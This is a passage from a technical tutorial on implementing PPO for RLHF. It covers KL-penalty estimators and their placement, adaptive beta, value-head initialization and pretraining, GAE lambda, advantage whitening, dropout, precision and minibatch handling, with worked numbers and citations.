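GRPO made it common to move the KL term from the reward to the loss, where gradients flow through it. Libraries and tutorials now contain both designs. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes the reward version as using the KL estimate as a fixed coefficient on the gradient, and the loss version as using it directly as a loss. It argues that implementers may choose a loss by how well it estimates the value of the KL, which is a different question from how well it works as a loss.

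Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the difference. Start with a single token, and let k be any unbiased estimate of the KL. The average of k depends on the policy's weights in two ways, because the weights affect both the value of k and how often the policy samples each token. The gradient has a part for each:

∇ KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇log π ]

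where E is the average over tokens sampled from the policy. If k is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only E[∇k], because the sampled tokens are fixed integers by then. If k is in the reward, the policy gradient computes only E[k ∇log π].

For k1, the reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of d is simply ∇log π. Its average is

E[ ∇log π ] = Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇ 1 = 0

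When k1 is used as a loss, its gradient therefore averages to zero and only adds noise. The whole gradient of the KL must then be in the other part, E[d ∇log π], which a policy gradient produces when the penalty is in the reward. PPO's clipping and repeated steps on one batch make this approximate, but the first step has the right direction.

Differentiating k2 gives d ∇log π, the same expression. So k2 gives the right gradient when used as a loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

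For k3, the gradient is (1 − e^(−d)) ∇log π. The 1 averages out as before. In the remaining term, e^(−d) turns the average over the policy into an average over the reference policy:

−Σ π (π_ref/π) ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇ KL(π_ref, π)

This is the gradient of the reversed divergence, which averages the log ratio over the reference policy's samples. (The names conflict in the literature. Many papers, including the next one discussed here, call the usual RLHF penalty "reverse KL", while Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the other direction.)

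The table shows the average push that each choice gives to token A's logit in the three-token vocabulary, per unit of β and learning rate. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.6. In the near case, the policy has the probabilities above, with A at 0.5, so the push should be positive. In the far case, the policy's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so A is too likely and the push should be negative.

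| | In the reward, near | In the reward, far | As a loss, near | As a loss, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | +0.102 | −0.158 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 | +0.002 | +0.078 | +0.102 | −0.158 |
| k3 | +0.002 | +0.142 | +0.100 | −0.300 |

The correct values are +0.102 and −0.158. As a loss, k3 is nearly right in the near case and almost twice as strong as it should be in the far one. In the reward, k2 and k3 have almost no effect near the reference policy and push the policy in the wrong direction far from it. This happens because they are never negative. When the overconfident policy samples one of the rare tokens, k1 gives that token a bonus, but k3 gives it a penalty of 0.9 or 2.4, compared with 0.07 for A, so the policy learns to avoid the rare tokens even more.

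Minimizing the reversed divergence also leads to a different final policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with scores of 0 and 1, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 0.1. The best policy under the usual objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(score/β), so it produces the lower-scoring response about once in 22,000 samples. The best policy under the reversed objective produces it about once in 21 samples.

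### Effects on later tokens

For a response of several tokens, the correct gradient weights each token by the sum of d from that token to the end:

Σₜ (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Each token's gradient should include the later terms because the token determines the contexts in which later tokens appear. A loss computed token by token omits them, even with k2. In ", he would", the comma's d is −0.33, so a token-level loss makes the comma more likely. But "would" has a large positive d, which brings the sum from the comma to the end to +0.26, so the full gradient makes the comma less likely. The gradient from one sample is noisy, but averaged over a batch, it trains the policy to avoid openings that lead it far from the reference policy.

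When the KL penalty is part of each token's reward, PPO accounts for a token's effect on later penalties without extra code, because the advantage already includes later rewards. At λ = 0.95, the value function's predictions replace part of the sum of those rewards. Penalties on earlier tokens can be left out because a token can't affect them. Some simple implementations subtract the whole penalty at the last token, which adds those earlier penalties back and makes the update noisier, although the objective stays the same.

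Tang and Munos compared these choices experimentally. In a toy problem with 100 options, training on k1 as a loss made the KL grow, probably because the noise moved the policy around at random. They then trained an 8B Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards for a given KL, and k1 as a loss did worst at every β. The policy stayed close to the reference policy in these runs, and the two directions of the divergence agree when the policies are close. Finally, they trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimizing only the KL. With the models starting that far apart, k3 as a token-level loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and the full gradient, which includes later tokens, was faster still.

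### What happened in full training runs

The most direct comparison of these choices is *A Comedy of Estimators*, by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition math problems in the MATH training set, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and limited to 1,024 tokens each.

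| Configuration | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best final accuracy |
| k1 as a loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β, both models |
| k3 as a loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, lower final accuracy |

Training Qwen with k1 as a loss was unstable at β = 1 and stable at β = 0.05. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether it was stable at β = 0.1. The stable runs performed much like training with no penalty, as expected, because the k1 loss has an expected gradient of zero.

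At β = 0.05, Qwen was more accurate with k1 in the reward than with k3 as a loss. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gain was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference from their measurements of the trained models.

They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The wrong-way push in the table above is an example of this bias. They also tested putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for k1 and k3. In the k3 row, for example, +0.002 and +0.100 add up to +0.102, and +0.142 and −0.300 add up to −0.158. In 150-step runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, both combinations beat k3 in the loss alone.

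These experiments used 7B and 8B models on mathematics, with rewards from checking the answers, and none of the main runs used PPO. The gaps may differ in size for a 1B summarizer with a learned reward model, but the direction of each gradient carries over because the derivation doesn't depend on model size or the source of the score. One additional run, closer to PPO, took several gradient steps on each batch with k1 in the reward, and training stayed stable.

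For a student, this supports keeping PPO's original design, with k1 in the reward and no KL term in the loss. The most likely mistakes are copying a loss function from a GRPO codebase and switching to k3 because the documentation calls it a better estimator, which is true for logging, where only the value matters. For verl, Shah and colleagues recommend turning on the KL penalty in the reward and selecting the `kl` estimator. For OpenRLHF, they recommend leaving the KL loss off and selecting `k1`.

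A quick way to check whether the KL penalty has any effect is to run twenty iterations twice from the same seed, with β ten times larger the second time. If the two KL curves look alike, the penalty is not restraining the policy, and a likely cause is using the k1 estimator in the loss.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three estimates look only at the token that the policy happened to sample, although both models compute probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of them. At each position in a sampled response, their estimator computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions:

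KLₜ = Σ π(a|sₜ) log [ π(a|sₜ) / π_ref(a|sₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the 50,257 tokens a. In the three-token vocabulary, this gives 0.021 every time, while k1 gives −0.182, 0.182 or 0.288 depending on the draw. The technique is called Rao-Blackwellization, after a theorem in statistics: replacing a random quantity by its average, given what is already known, can't increase the variance. Some randomness remains because the contexts still come from sampled responses. In the movie-review test, the deviation fell from 0.16 with k1 to 0.11, and the estimate stayed unbiased.

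Amini and colleagues also derived the matching gradient and used it to fine-tune GPT-2 with an improved version of REINFORCE. Over five runs, reward and KL varied much less than with k1. They then trained 18 models with each method, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Their method produced 76% of the models with the best reward for a given KL, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. This evidence is unusually relevant to a student because the model was small and the score came from a learned sentiment classifier, though the texts were movie reviews and the algorithm was not PPO.

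Replacing k1 with the exact KLₜ in PPO's reward does not reproduce their method. KLₜ depends on the context before token t, not on which token the policy picks, so it gives the update no information about whether that token was a good choice. If the response were a single token, the penalty would have no effect. Their gradient also includes the direct derivative of KLₜ, which PPO code would have to supply by adding a KLₜ term to the loss.

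Computing the exact KL is a simple improvement for logging, though its main drawback is memory use. Storing log probabilities over the full vocabulary for 512 responses of 53 tokens takes about 5.5 GB per model in 32-bit numbers, so the code should process a few responses at a time and keep only the sums.

### Sum over tokens, not average

The KL in the objective is a total over the response, and per-token penalties add up to it. Errors arise when an implementation computes one penalty per response and averages d over the tokens instead of summing it. This divides the effective β by the response length, so a β of 0.05 becomes 0.0009 for a 53-token summary and 0.0025 for a 20-token one. The penalty becomes negligible and no longer grows with the number of tokens over which the response drifts.

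Published KL values are also hard to compare unless you know whether they are per token or per response. A KL of 6 per response is 0.25 per token for the 24-token responses in the style tasks and 0.11 for a 53-token summary. Lambert's lecture code sums KL over the tokens of each response, and a student who logs the same sum can compare it with the values in most RLHF papers.

The same β has a different effect in the loss than in the reward. Whitening the advantages rescales the score and a penalty in the reward together, but it leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged. If the raw advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, whitening doubles the policy term, so a KL term in the loss has half its nominal weight relative to the policy term. Lambert reports that the training library open-instruct uses a fixed 0.05 in the loss. The 2024 summarization recipe also uses 0.05 but applies it in the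 reward, so the two settings are not equivalent.

### Fixed or adaptive beta

OpenAI's 2019 code does not keep β constant. The programmer chooses a target KL, and after each iteration a controller adjusts β:

error = clip( KL / target − 1, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + error × n / horizon)

Here n is the number of responses in the batch. For the style tasks, β starts at 0.15, the target is 6 and the horizon is 10,000. The relevant KL for the controller is between the current policy and the frozen reference policy, as in Lambert's version of the formula, rather than the "previous" policy described in the post.

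Suppose the measured KL is 9 and the batch has 512 responses. The controller clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises β by 0.2 × 512 / 10,000, or about 1%, from 0.15 to 0.1515. Because of the clip, a KL of 60 would produce the same increase. β needs at least 68 iterations to double, so the controller is too slow to prevent a collapse that happens within ten iterations.

It is normal for β to fall by 1% per iteration at the start of a run, because the KL starts at zero, far below the target. If the policy takes 50 iterations to reach a KL of 6, β will have dropped to about 0.09.

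The controller makes some other bugs worse. If the code passes it the average KL per token instead of the sum, the value is near 0.25 when it should be near 6, so the controller keeps lowering β. After 500 iterations, β is below 0.001. A negative KL estimate from truncated sampling also makes the controller keep lowering β. If the KL penalty has the wrong sign, a high KL raises β, which increases the bonus for drifting and raises the KL further.

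The main argument for the controller is that runs with different seeds end up at a similar KL, so their scores are easier to compare. It also adjusts β until the KL reaches the target, whatever the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. This would help a student who has no reliable β to copy.

According to Lambert, most current projects nonetheless use a small fixed β. Hugging Face deleted the controller when it rewrote its library. Many projects that train reasoning models have dropped the penalty, and Shah and colleagues found that training without one worked best in a code-reasoning experiment with a 4B model. The reward in this kind of training comes from checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The case for a penalty is much stronger in RLHF on a small model, where a run can drift far from the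 reference policy and get high scores for summaries that a judge rejects.

A fixed β is better for debugging because the effect of a code change shows up in the KL curve, whereas a controller would partly hide it by changing β. The 2024 recipe's value of 0.05 is a reasonable start for scores that are centered but not divided by their standard deviation. A student who uses the controller should plot β next to the KL, because the KL can stay near 6 and look healthy while β climbs from 0.15 to 1.

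## The value head and advantage estimation

Early in a run the value head's predictions are wrong, and the errors pass through the advantages into the policy update.

### How a wrong value reaches the policy

V(sₜ) should equal the total reward still to come, averaged over the ways the current policy might finish the response. Huang and colleagues point out in their 2023 post that the value head reads the prompt along with the response so far, because a summary's likely score depends on the text it summarizes.

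Write eₜ for the prediction minus the true value. With γ = 1, substituting into the GAE formula gives

error in Aₜ = −eₜ + (1 − λ)(eₜ₊₁ + λ eₜ₊₂ + λ² eₜ₊₃ + … )

The term −eₜ depends only on the text before token t, so it is the same whichever token the policy samples next. Its effect cancels over many samples from the same context, so it only adds noise. The terms in brackets depend on what the policy writes next, so they can favor one token over another. They vanish at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, each has a weight of 5% or less, but if the error is constant across a long response, they add up to nearly the full error.

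### Zero weights or random ones

The value head and the reward head each have one weight for each of the d numbers in the network's last hidden state, plus a bias. OpenAI's 2019 code initializes both biases and the value head's weights to zero, but draws the reward head's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(d + 1).

The table shows what each choice does to the three-token example, with λ at 0.95. The random values are invented.

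| | "," | " he" | " would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| Advantage, all values zero | 0.331 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Random values | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, random values | −1.17 | 1.14 | −0.60 |

If the value head predicts zero everywhere, every token gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Zero is also the best constant prediction if the scores average zero. If the predictions are random, the comma and "would" get negative advantages, so the update lowers the probability of two of the three tokens even though the response earned a positive reward.

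The noise is most harmful at the start of a response. In a 53-token summary, if every value estimate is zero, the first token's advantage is 7% of the score. If the scores and the random values both have a standard deviation of 1, the noise at that token is about 14 times as large as the signal.

Students often initialize the value head randomly by accident, because they build both heads from the same class or keep PyTorch's default initialization, which isn't zero either. Setting the value head's weight and bias to zero fixes this and takes two lines of code.

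OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper gives the distribution of the reward head's initial weights as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), while the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo in both write-ups. It may only be a difference in notation, because statisticians usually write the variance in that position, and the two variances match. PyTorch's function takes the standard deviation, so a student who enters the printed formula for GPT-2 (d = 768) gets weights with a standard deviation of about 0.0013 instead of 0.036. The harm is probably small because the reward model then trains on 92,858 comparisons, but neither write-up tests this.

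### Starting from a copy of the reward model

The 2024 paper initializes the value network as a copy of the reward model, a practice that comes from OpenAI's 2020 study and that *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes as typical. Huang and colleagues write that this can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce drift, but they cite earlier work for this and don't compare the copy with a value head initialized to zero.

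However, a reward model's outputs before EOS are untrained and mostly negative, so it is not a value function. The values in the table are the reward model's outputs at the end of the "leave me alone?" summary, which a value model newly initialized from the reward model would reproduce. The KL penalty is zero, as in the first iteration.

| | " me" | " alone" | "?" | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 |
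| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Advantage | 4.91 | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.41 |

The advantages grow towards the start of the response because the copied values there are too low. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found the same pattern when they trained a 32B model on mathematics problems. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Yuan and colleagues attribute both changes to the bias in the values.

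They don't explain why large advantages on early tokens should shorten a response, but the error formula suggests a reason. An EOS token ends the response, so its advantage includes no later errors. The advantage of a token that continues the response includes the errors after it, which are negative. Suppose the copy predicts −4.5 at every later position and the finished summary would score 0.65. A token with ten more to come then gets credit for 0.40 × (−4.5) + 0.60 × 0.65, or about −1.42. An EOS token at the same position gets credit for the actual score of the shortened summary, so stopping is favored whenever that score is above −1.42. With hundreds of tokens to go, the threshold drops to nearly −4.5.

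A summary of at most 53 tokens leaves less room for this, and training gradually corrects the value network. The larger models in the 2024 paper trained well from a copy, but a student who uses one should still watch the response length over the first few dozen iterations.

### Training the value function before the policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to train the value function before PPO starts. They freeze the policy, keep sampling responses from it, and train the value network on the rewards those responses receive. When its predictions stop improving, they save it and load it for every later run. (The paper recommends continuing until both the value loss and the explained variance are low, which must be a slip, because a good value function has a high explained variance.)

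*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined this with six other changes, again on a 32B model. Both papers report the percentage of problems solved on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition.

| | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Without separate λ for policy and value | 29.4 | 33 |

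Value pretraining mattered more than any other change in *VAPO*, but how long it should last is less clear. Yuan and colleagues compared 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining, and after 100 steps of PPO the models scored 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, respectively. They suspect that the model pretrained for 150 steps overfitted. The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They think the predictions reached the right range during the fast phase, and the network learned which tokens matter during the slow phase, which a brief warm-up would miss.

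These results come from responses thousands of tokens long, scored by a rule-based answer check rather than a learned reward model, so they are weak evidence of how much a summarizer would gain. A value head initialized to zero also has no position bias to correct. The precaution takes few steps, though. For PPO with learned reward models, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) updates only the value model for the first 30 steps, which would be 1.5% of a 1,950-iteration run.

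If the policy and value head share a network, everything except the head must stay frozen during this phase. Otherwise the value loss changes the policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy should stay at zero until the policy starts training, which makes this mistake easy to catch.

### Choosing λ

The separate λ in the table addresses how slowly the reward travels back through a response. The value function's target, Aₜ + V(sₜ), gives the full return the same small weight as the advantage does. If a 53-token response scores 4.5 and all the values start at zero, the first token's target at λ = 0.95 is 0.31. At the same λ, less than 1% of the reward reaches a token 100 positions before the end. The target rises as the predictions for later tokens improve, so the value function learns from the end of the response backwards. With λ = 1, the target is 4.5 from the start.

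Yuan and colleagues therefore compute the value targets with λ = 1 and the policy's advantages with λ = 0.95. A squared-error loss tolerates noisy targets, they argue, while a policy gradient suffers more from noise. Holding the value function at 1, they tried four settings for the policy:

| λ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

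The last score matches the one "without separate λ" in the earlier table, so that row apparently had both settings at 1. It shows how much a noisy policy gradient hurts performance, but it doesn't test slow value learning.

*VinePPO* reached a different conclusion about the policy. It searched λ from 0.95 to 1 with a 1.1B model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and found that 1 worked best. It used the same λ for the policy's advantages and the value targets, so the gain may have come from better value targets. Its model is closer in size to a student's, but its rewards again came from checking answers.

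*VAPO* ties the policy's λ to the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This formula gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. It is unsuitable for a summarizer because it gives 0.62 at 53 tokens, zero at 20, and a negative number below that.

For short responses, a λ of 0.95 is a sound default for both the advantages and the value targets, since the 2024 summarization runs used it. If the value function learns slowly, it is worth setting the value targets to the plain sum of later rewards instead. This takes one extra line of code, although none of these papers tests it on summaries.

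At λ = 1, the advantage must equal the sum of the remaining rewards minus V(sₜ), which gives a quick unit test. With the random values above, the advantages should be −1.14, 1.11 and −0.60.

### Shared or separate networks

A value head on a shared network computes V = w · h + b, where h is the last hidden state. The gradients of the squared error are

with respect to w: 2(V − target) h

with respect to h: 2(V − target) w

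When the value head's weights w are zero, the gradient of the value loss with respect to the hidden state h is also zero. The head itself learns from the first step, but the value loss can't change the shared layers until w has moved away from zero. With a randomly initialized head, the value loss affects the layers that generate the text immediately, when the head's errors are largest.

When the policy and value function share a network, the value-loss coefficient (0.1 in the 2024 recipe) sets how strongly the value loss affects the shared weights relative to the policy loss. When the value function has its own network, the coefficient has much less effect, because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, which mostly cancels a constant factor. The coefficient still matters if the code clips the combined gradient norm of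 both networks, or if the gradients are very small. Some implementations also multiply the value loss by ½, which halves the effective coefficient.

To speed up a separate value network, you can raise its learning rate. *VAPO* uses 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the value network and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy, on the grounds that the value network has to keep up with a changing policy. *Probing Preference Representations* uses a lower rate for the value network (5 × 10⁻⁶) than for the policy (1 × 10⁻⁵), so there is no agreed ratio.

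The main drawback of a separate value network is the memory it needs. *VinePPO* puts this at 112 GB for a 7B model with its optimizer, or 16 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, a 1B model needs 16 GB and the smallest GPT-2 about 2 GB. A student working with GPT-2 can therefore use separate networks, which keep a bad value loss from damaging the policy.

Initializing the value network as a copy of the reward model only works if it is separate from the policy. The reward model's head is trained to read that model's own layers, so it may output meaningless values when attached to the policy's layers. The network must also actually be copied, because assigning the reward model to a second name in Python creates no new network, and training the value network would then change the reward model too. This bug can be detected by scoring a fixed text with the reward model before and after an iteration,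 since the score should not change.

### Value clipping

OpenAI's code clips the value function in much the same way as the policy. *VinePPO* writes out the loss, with G for the target, V_old for the prediction stored at rollout time and ε′ for the clipping range:

value loss = ½ mean [ max( (V − G)², (clip(V, V_old − ε′, V_old + ε′) − G)² ) ]

Suppose V_old is 0, the target is 4.5 and ε′ is 0.2. If a gradient step raises V to 0.3, the clipped prediction is 0.2, which has a larger squared error than the unclipped one (18.49 against 17.64). The loss uses the larger error, which is constant here, so the token contributes no more gradient in this iteration. If V falls to −0.3, away from the target, the unclipped error is larger and the full gradient applies. Writing min instead of max reverses this, so the loss stops correcting predictions that have moved away from their targets.

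The clipping range is in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores are uncentered with a mean of 4.8, a value head that starts at zero needs about 24 iterations to reach that mean at 0.2 per iteration. Centering the scores removes most of this gap. Both the 2024 recipe and *VinePPO* clip at 0.2, but neither reports results without clipping. If the value loss stays high and many predictions are at the edge of the range, the student can raise ε′ or turn clipping off.

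### Whitening the advantages

When PPO code whitens the advantages before the policy update, it should compute the mean and variance over the whole batch. Whitening the three-token response by itself would turn its zero-head advantages (0.331, 0.296 and 0.305) into 1.37, −0.98 and −0.39, so the update would make the second and third tokens less likely because of trivial differences. In multi-GPU training, *VinePPO* computes the statistics across all GPUs. On one GPU, code that processes a few responses at a time to save memory makes the same error if it whitens each group separately.

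The mean and standard deviation used for whitening should also be computed with the response mask. Suppose the real advantages have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each response has 20 real tokens in a 53-column block, with zeros in the padding. Including the zeros gives a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.78. After whitening, the real tokens average +0.80 instead of zero, so the update tends to reinforce whatever the policy sampled. The padding positions get −0.48, which does further harm if the policy loss also lacks a mask.

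The code also needs to compute the value targets before it whitens the advantages, because each target is the value plus the raw advantage. In the first worked example, "would" has a value of 0.50 and an advantage of −0.195, so its target is 0.305, which correctly equals its reward. If the code has already whitened the advantage to, for example, −1.2, the target becomes −0.70, and the value head trains on a number that doesn't correspond to any reward.

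### Measuring whether the value function works

The value loss is hard to read because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Explained variance avoids this:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(G − V)² / Σ(G − mean of G)²

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average. Because actual returns are noisy, even a good value function scores below 1. G should be the plain sum of later rewards, whatever λ the training uses. At λ = 0.95, the training targets contain the value function's own predictions, so comparing V with them makes V look better than it is.

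With a value head initialized to zero, the metric should start near 0 if the scores average zero, or near −6.3 with the uncentered scores of the 6.9B reward model. It should then rise over the first part of the run. If it stays at or below zero, likely causes are whitened targets, a missing one-position shift or a learning rate that is too low. Plotting the average advantage by position in the response, as Yuan and colleagues did, shows whether the values are biased towards one end.

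A high explained variance doesn't guarantee useful advantages. The value networks in *VinePPO* reached an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. *VinePPO* estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations from it and averaging their rewards. For a 7B model on competition mathematics, the share of the value network's predictions within 0.05 of this estimate rose to only 65%. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, the value network picked the best one about as often as random choice would for most of training.

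Differences between prompts probably explain how both results can hold. Suppose the average reward has a variance of 0.09 across prompts, while the variance between steps within a prompt is only 0.01. A value function that has learned only each prompt's average gets an explained variance of 0.9, but it can't tell a good step from a bad one. It still reduces noise, but no more than the group average in RLOO does.

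The same test takes little compute when summaries are short. A student can cut ten summaries in half, sample 64 endings for each, and compare the average total reward of those endings with the value head's prediction at the cut. That takes 640 short generations, slightly more than one training batch. If the standard deviation between endings is 1.9, each average has a standard error of about 0.24. To test whether the value head can rank openings within a prompt, all ten summaries should be of the same post.

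## The policy update: ratios, dropout, minibatches and the optimizer

After computing the advantages, the code recomputes the log probabilities of the sampled tokens, forms the probability ratios and takes a gradient step. It repeats this several times on the same rollout. Before the first step, every ratio should be 1 because the policy hasn't changed since the rollout.

### Every ratio starts at 1

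Before the first gradient step of an iteration, the policy is still the model that generated the responses. The new log probabilities should match the stored ones, so every ratio is 1 and the clipped fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clipping range, is 0. If whitening gave the advantages a mean of zero, the policy loss is also 0, which is normal because the gradient is not zero.

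The test applies in every iteration, before the optimizer's first step. Code that confuses the reference policy with the rollout policy passes in the first iteration, but later in the run its ratios for the three tokens of the earlier example would start at 0.72, 0.96 and 1.89. Clipping then blocks any further increase for a token that is already 20% more likely than under the reference policy, so the score stalls while the clipped fraction climbs.

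The ratios should change after the first step. If they stay at exactly 1, the code may be recomputing the "old" log probabilities inside the loop, or the optimizer may have been given the weights of a different copy of the model. Storing the weights themselves in BF16 can have nearly the same effect. A BF16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding discards an update of 0.000003, a typical size at the learning rates used here. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

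If the code takes a single gradient step per rollout, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. This is a legitimate choice, since one to four steps per batch are common, according to Lambert.

The test can't detect an error that all passes share, such as a missing division by the temperature. It also doesn't check the advantages. If the code shuffles the responses without applying the same order to the advantages, every ratio is still 1, but the model trains on responses paired with the wrong advantages.

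### Dropout

Dropout sets a random subset of a network's internal values to zero in each forward pass, which reduces overfitting in ordinary training. In PPO, it causes two passes over the same text to produce different log probabilities. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in their 2024 recipe because it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the ratios away from 1 before any update.

If dropout gives the log ratios a standard deviation of 0.1, about 5% of tokens start outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% do, and the approximate KL divergence between the two passes is 0.02. Some PPO code stops updating on a batch once this divergence passes a threshold, which is 0.01 by default in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for its teaching code. Dropout noise can therefore stop the update before it begins, as *Consistent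 Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports on control tasks. Without the threshold, training was stable but performance was notably lower. Saving the random dropout pattern from the rollout and reusing it in the update fixed the problem.

In a counterexample from robotics, *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023) removed dropout from an existing controller, MetaMorph, whose ratios did not start at 1, and performance fell sharply. Without dropout, the ratios moved much further during the update, so the paper concludes that the policy was probably changing too much per iteration. Dropout seems to have masked an overly large update, and a lower learning rate might have worked just as well.

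GPT-2's configuration in the Transformers library sets dropout to 10%, while Pythia's sets it to zero, so the same code can pass the ratio test on Pythia and fail on GPT-2. The library loads models with dropout inactive, but most training loops call `policy.train()` before the update, which turns it on. Setting every dropout probability in the model to zero reliably fixes this. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, has its own dropout setting, which many example configurations set to 0.05.

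### Precision, masks and stored log probabilities

If dropout is off and the ratios still differ from 1, the two passes are doing different arithmetic, even if both nominally run in BF16. Ke and colleagues point out that an implementation can store results in BF16 without rounding every intermediate value to it. One implementation may round after each operation, while another keeps 32-bit values through two operations and rounds once. A student can create this difference by converting the model to BF16 for the rollout pass and using automatic mixed precision for the training pass. Using the same function for both passes, and changing only whether gradients are tracked, removes most such causes.

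Unlike rounding, a mask error produces large deviations in some rows, typically those with the most padding, and does not affect unpadded rows. Padding can also distort the logged numbers even when the loss is correct. The PPO listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, averages the loss, approximate KL and clipped fraction over every position in the array, so it needs the response mask when responses differ in length. Without the mask, a true clipped fraction of 5% would appear as 1.9% for 20 real tokens in a 53-column block.

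Log probabilities stored from a separate inference engine can also keep PPO's ratio from starting at 1, because the ratio then includes the mismatch between the engine and the training code. If a token has probability 0.5 in the training code and 0.4 in the engine, its ratio starts at 1.25, and clipping removes its gradient when the advantage is positive. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies PPO's clipping only to the ratio computed within the training code and handles the mismatch separately.

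There is no established threshold for a harmless deviation, but deviations can be compared with the change that a real update makes. In the reference run of the optimizer comparison described below, the changes in log probability had a standard deviation of about 0.027. Deviations below 0.001, which 32-bit arithmetic should easily achieve, are negligible by comparison. An average deviation of 0.01, which is plausible in BF16, is more than a third of the real change, though it mostly averages out and is far too small to trigger clipping. Any token that starts outside the clipping range needs an explanation.

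For GPT-2, the explanation may be BF16 rounding. A single rounding step on a large logit can move a token's ratio to 1.65 or 0.61, which is another reason to run GPT-2 in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Batch, minibatch and microbatch

Huang and colleagues illustrate the three sizes in their 2023 post with a batch of eight responses, numbered 0 to 7. The batch is everything in one rollout. A minibatch is the set of responses behind one optimizer step, here four. A microbatch is what fits in memory at once, here two. One pass over the batch in their printed example goes like this:

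1. Shuffle the responses into the order 6, 4, 0, 7, 3, 5, 1, 2.
2. Compute gradients for 6 and 4, then for 0 and 7, adding them up.
3. Take an optimizer step and reset the gradients to zero.
4. Do the same for 3 and 5, then 1 and 2, and take the second step.

Four passes make eight optimizer steps, each using a gradient from four responses. The post's output shows "a backward pass" once per minibatch, but in PyTorch the code should call `backward()` after every microbatch, which adds to the stored gradients and frees the memory used by that microbatch's activations. Waiting until all the forward passes are done would keep every microbatch's activations in memory, which microbatches are meant to avoid.

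The most damaging mistake is to step the optimizer after every microbatch. In the example, this doubles the number of steps. In the 2024 recipe, with 512 responses in a single minibatch and microbatches of eight, it turns four steps per iteration into 256. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, so each of those steps is about as long as a correct one, and the policy moves much further per iteration, in noisier directions. The mistake can be detected from the ratios, because only the first microbatch starts at 1, but printing the number of optimizer steps after one iteration is quicker.

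Resetting the gradients inside the microbatch loop has the opposite effect, because only the last microbatch then contributes to the update. With 64 microbatches of eight responses each, the update uses only eight of the 512 responses.

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a line-by-line study of OpenAI's PPO code for games and robotics, lists two further errors. The first is drawing each minibatch at random from the batch instead of shuffling the batch and splitting it. If the code twice draws four responses out of eight, each response has a 25% chance of being left out of that pass. The second is always updating on the whole batch, but this is not an error for language models, because the 2024 recipe does it too.

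### Responses of unequal length

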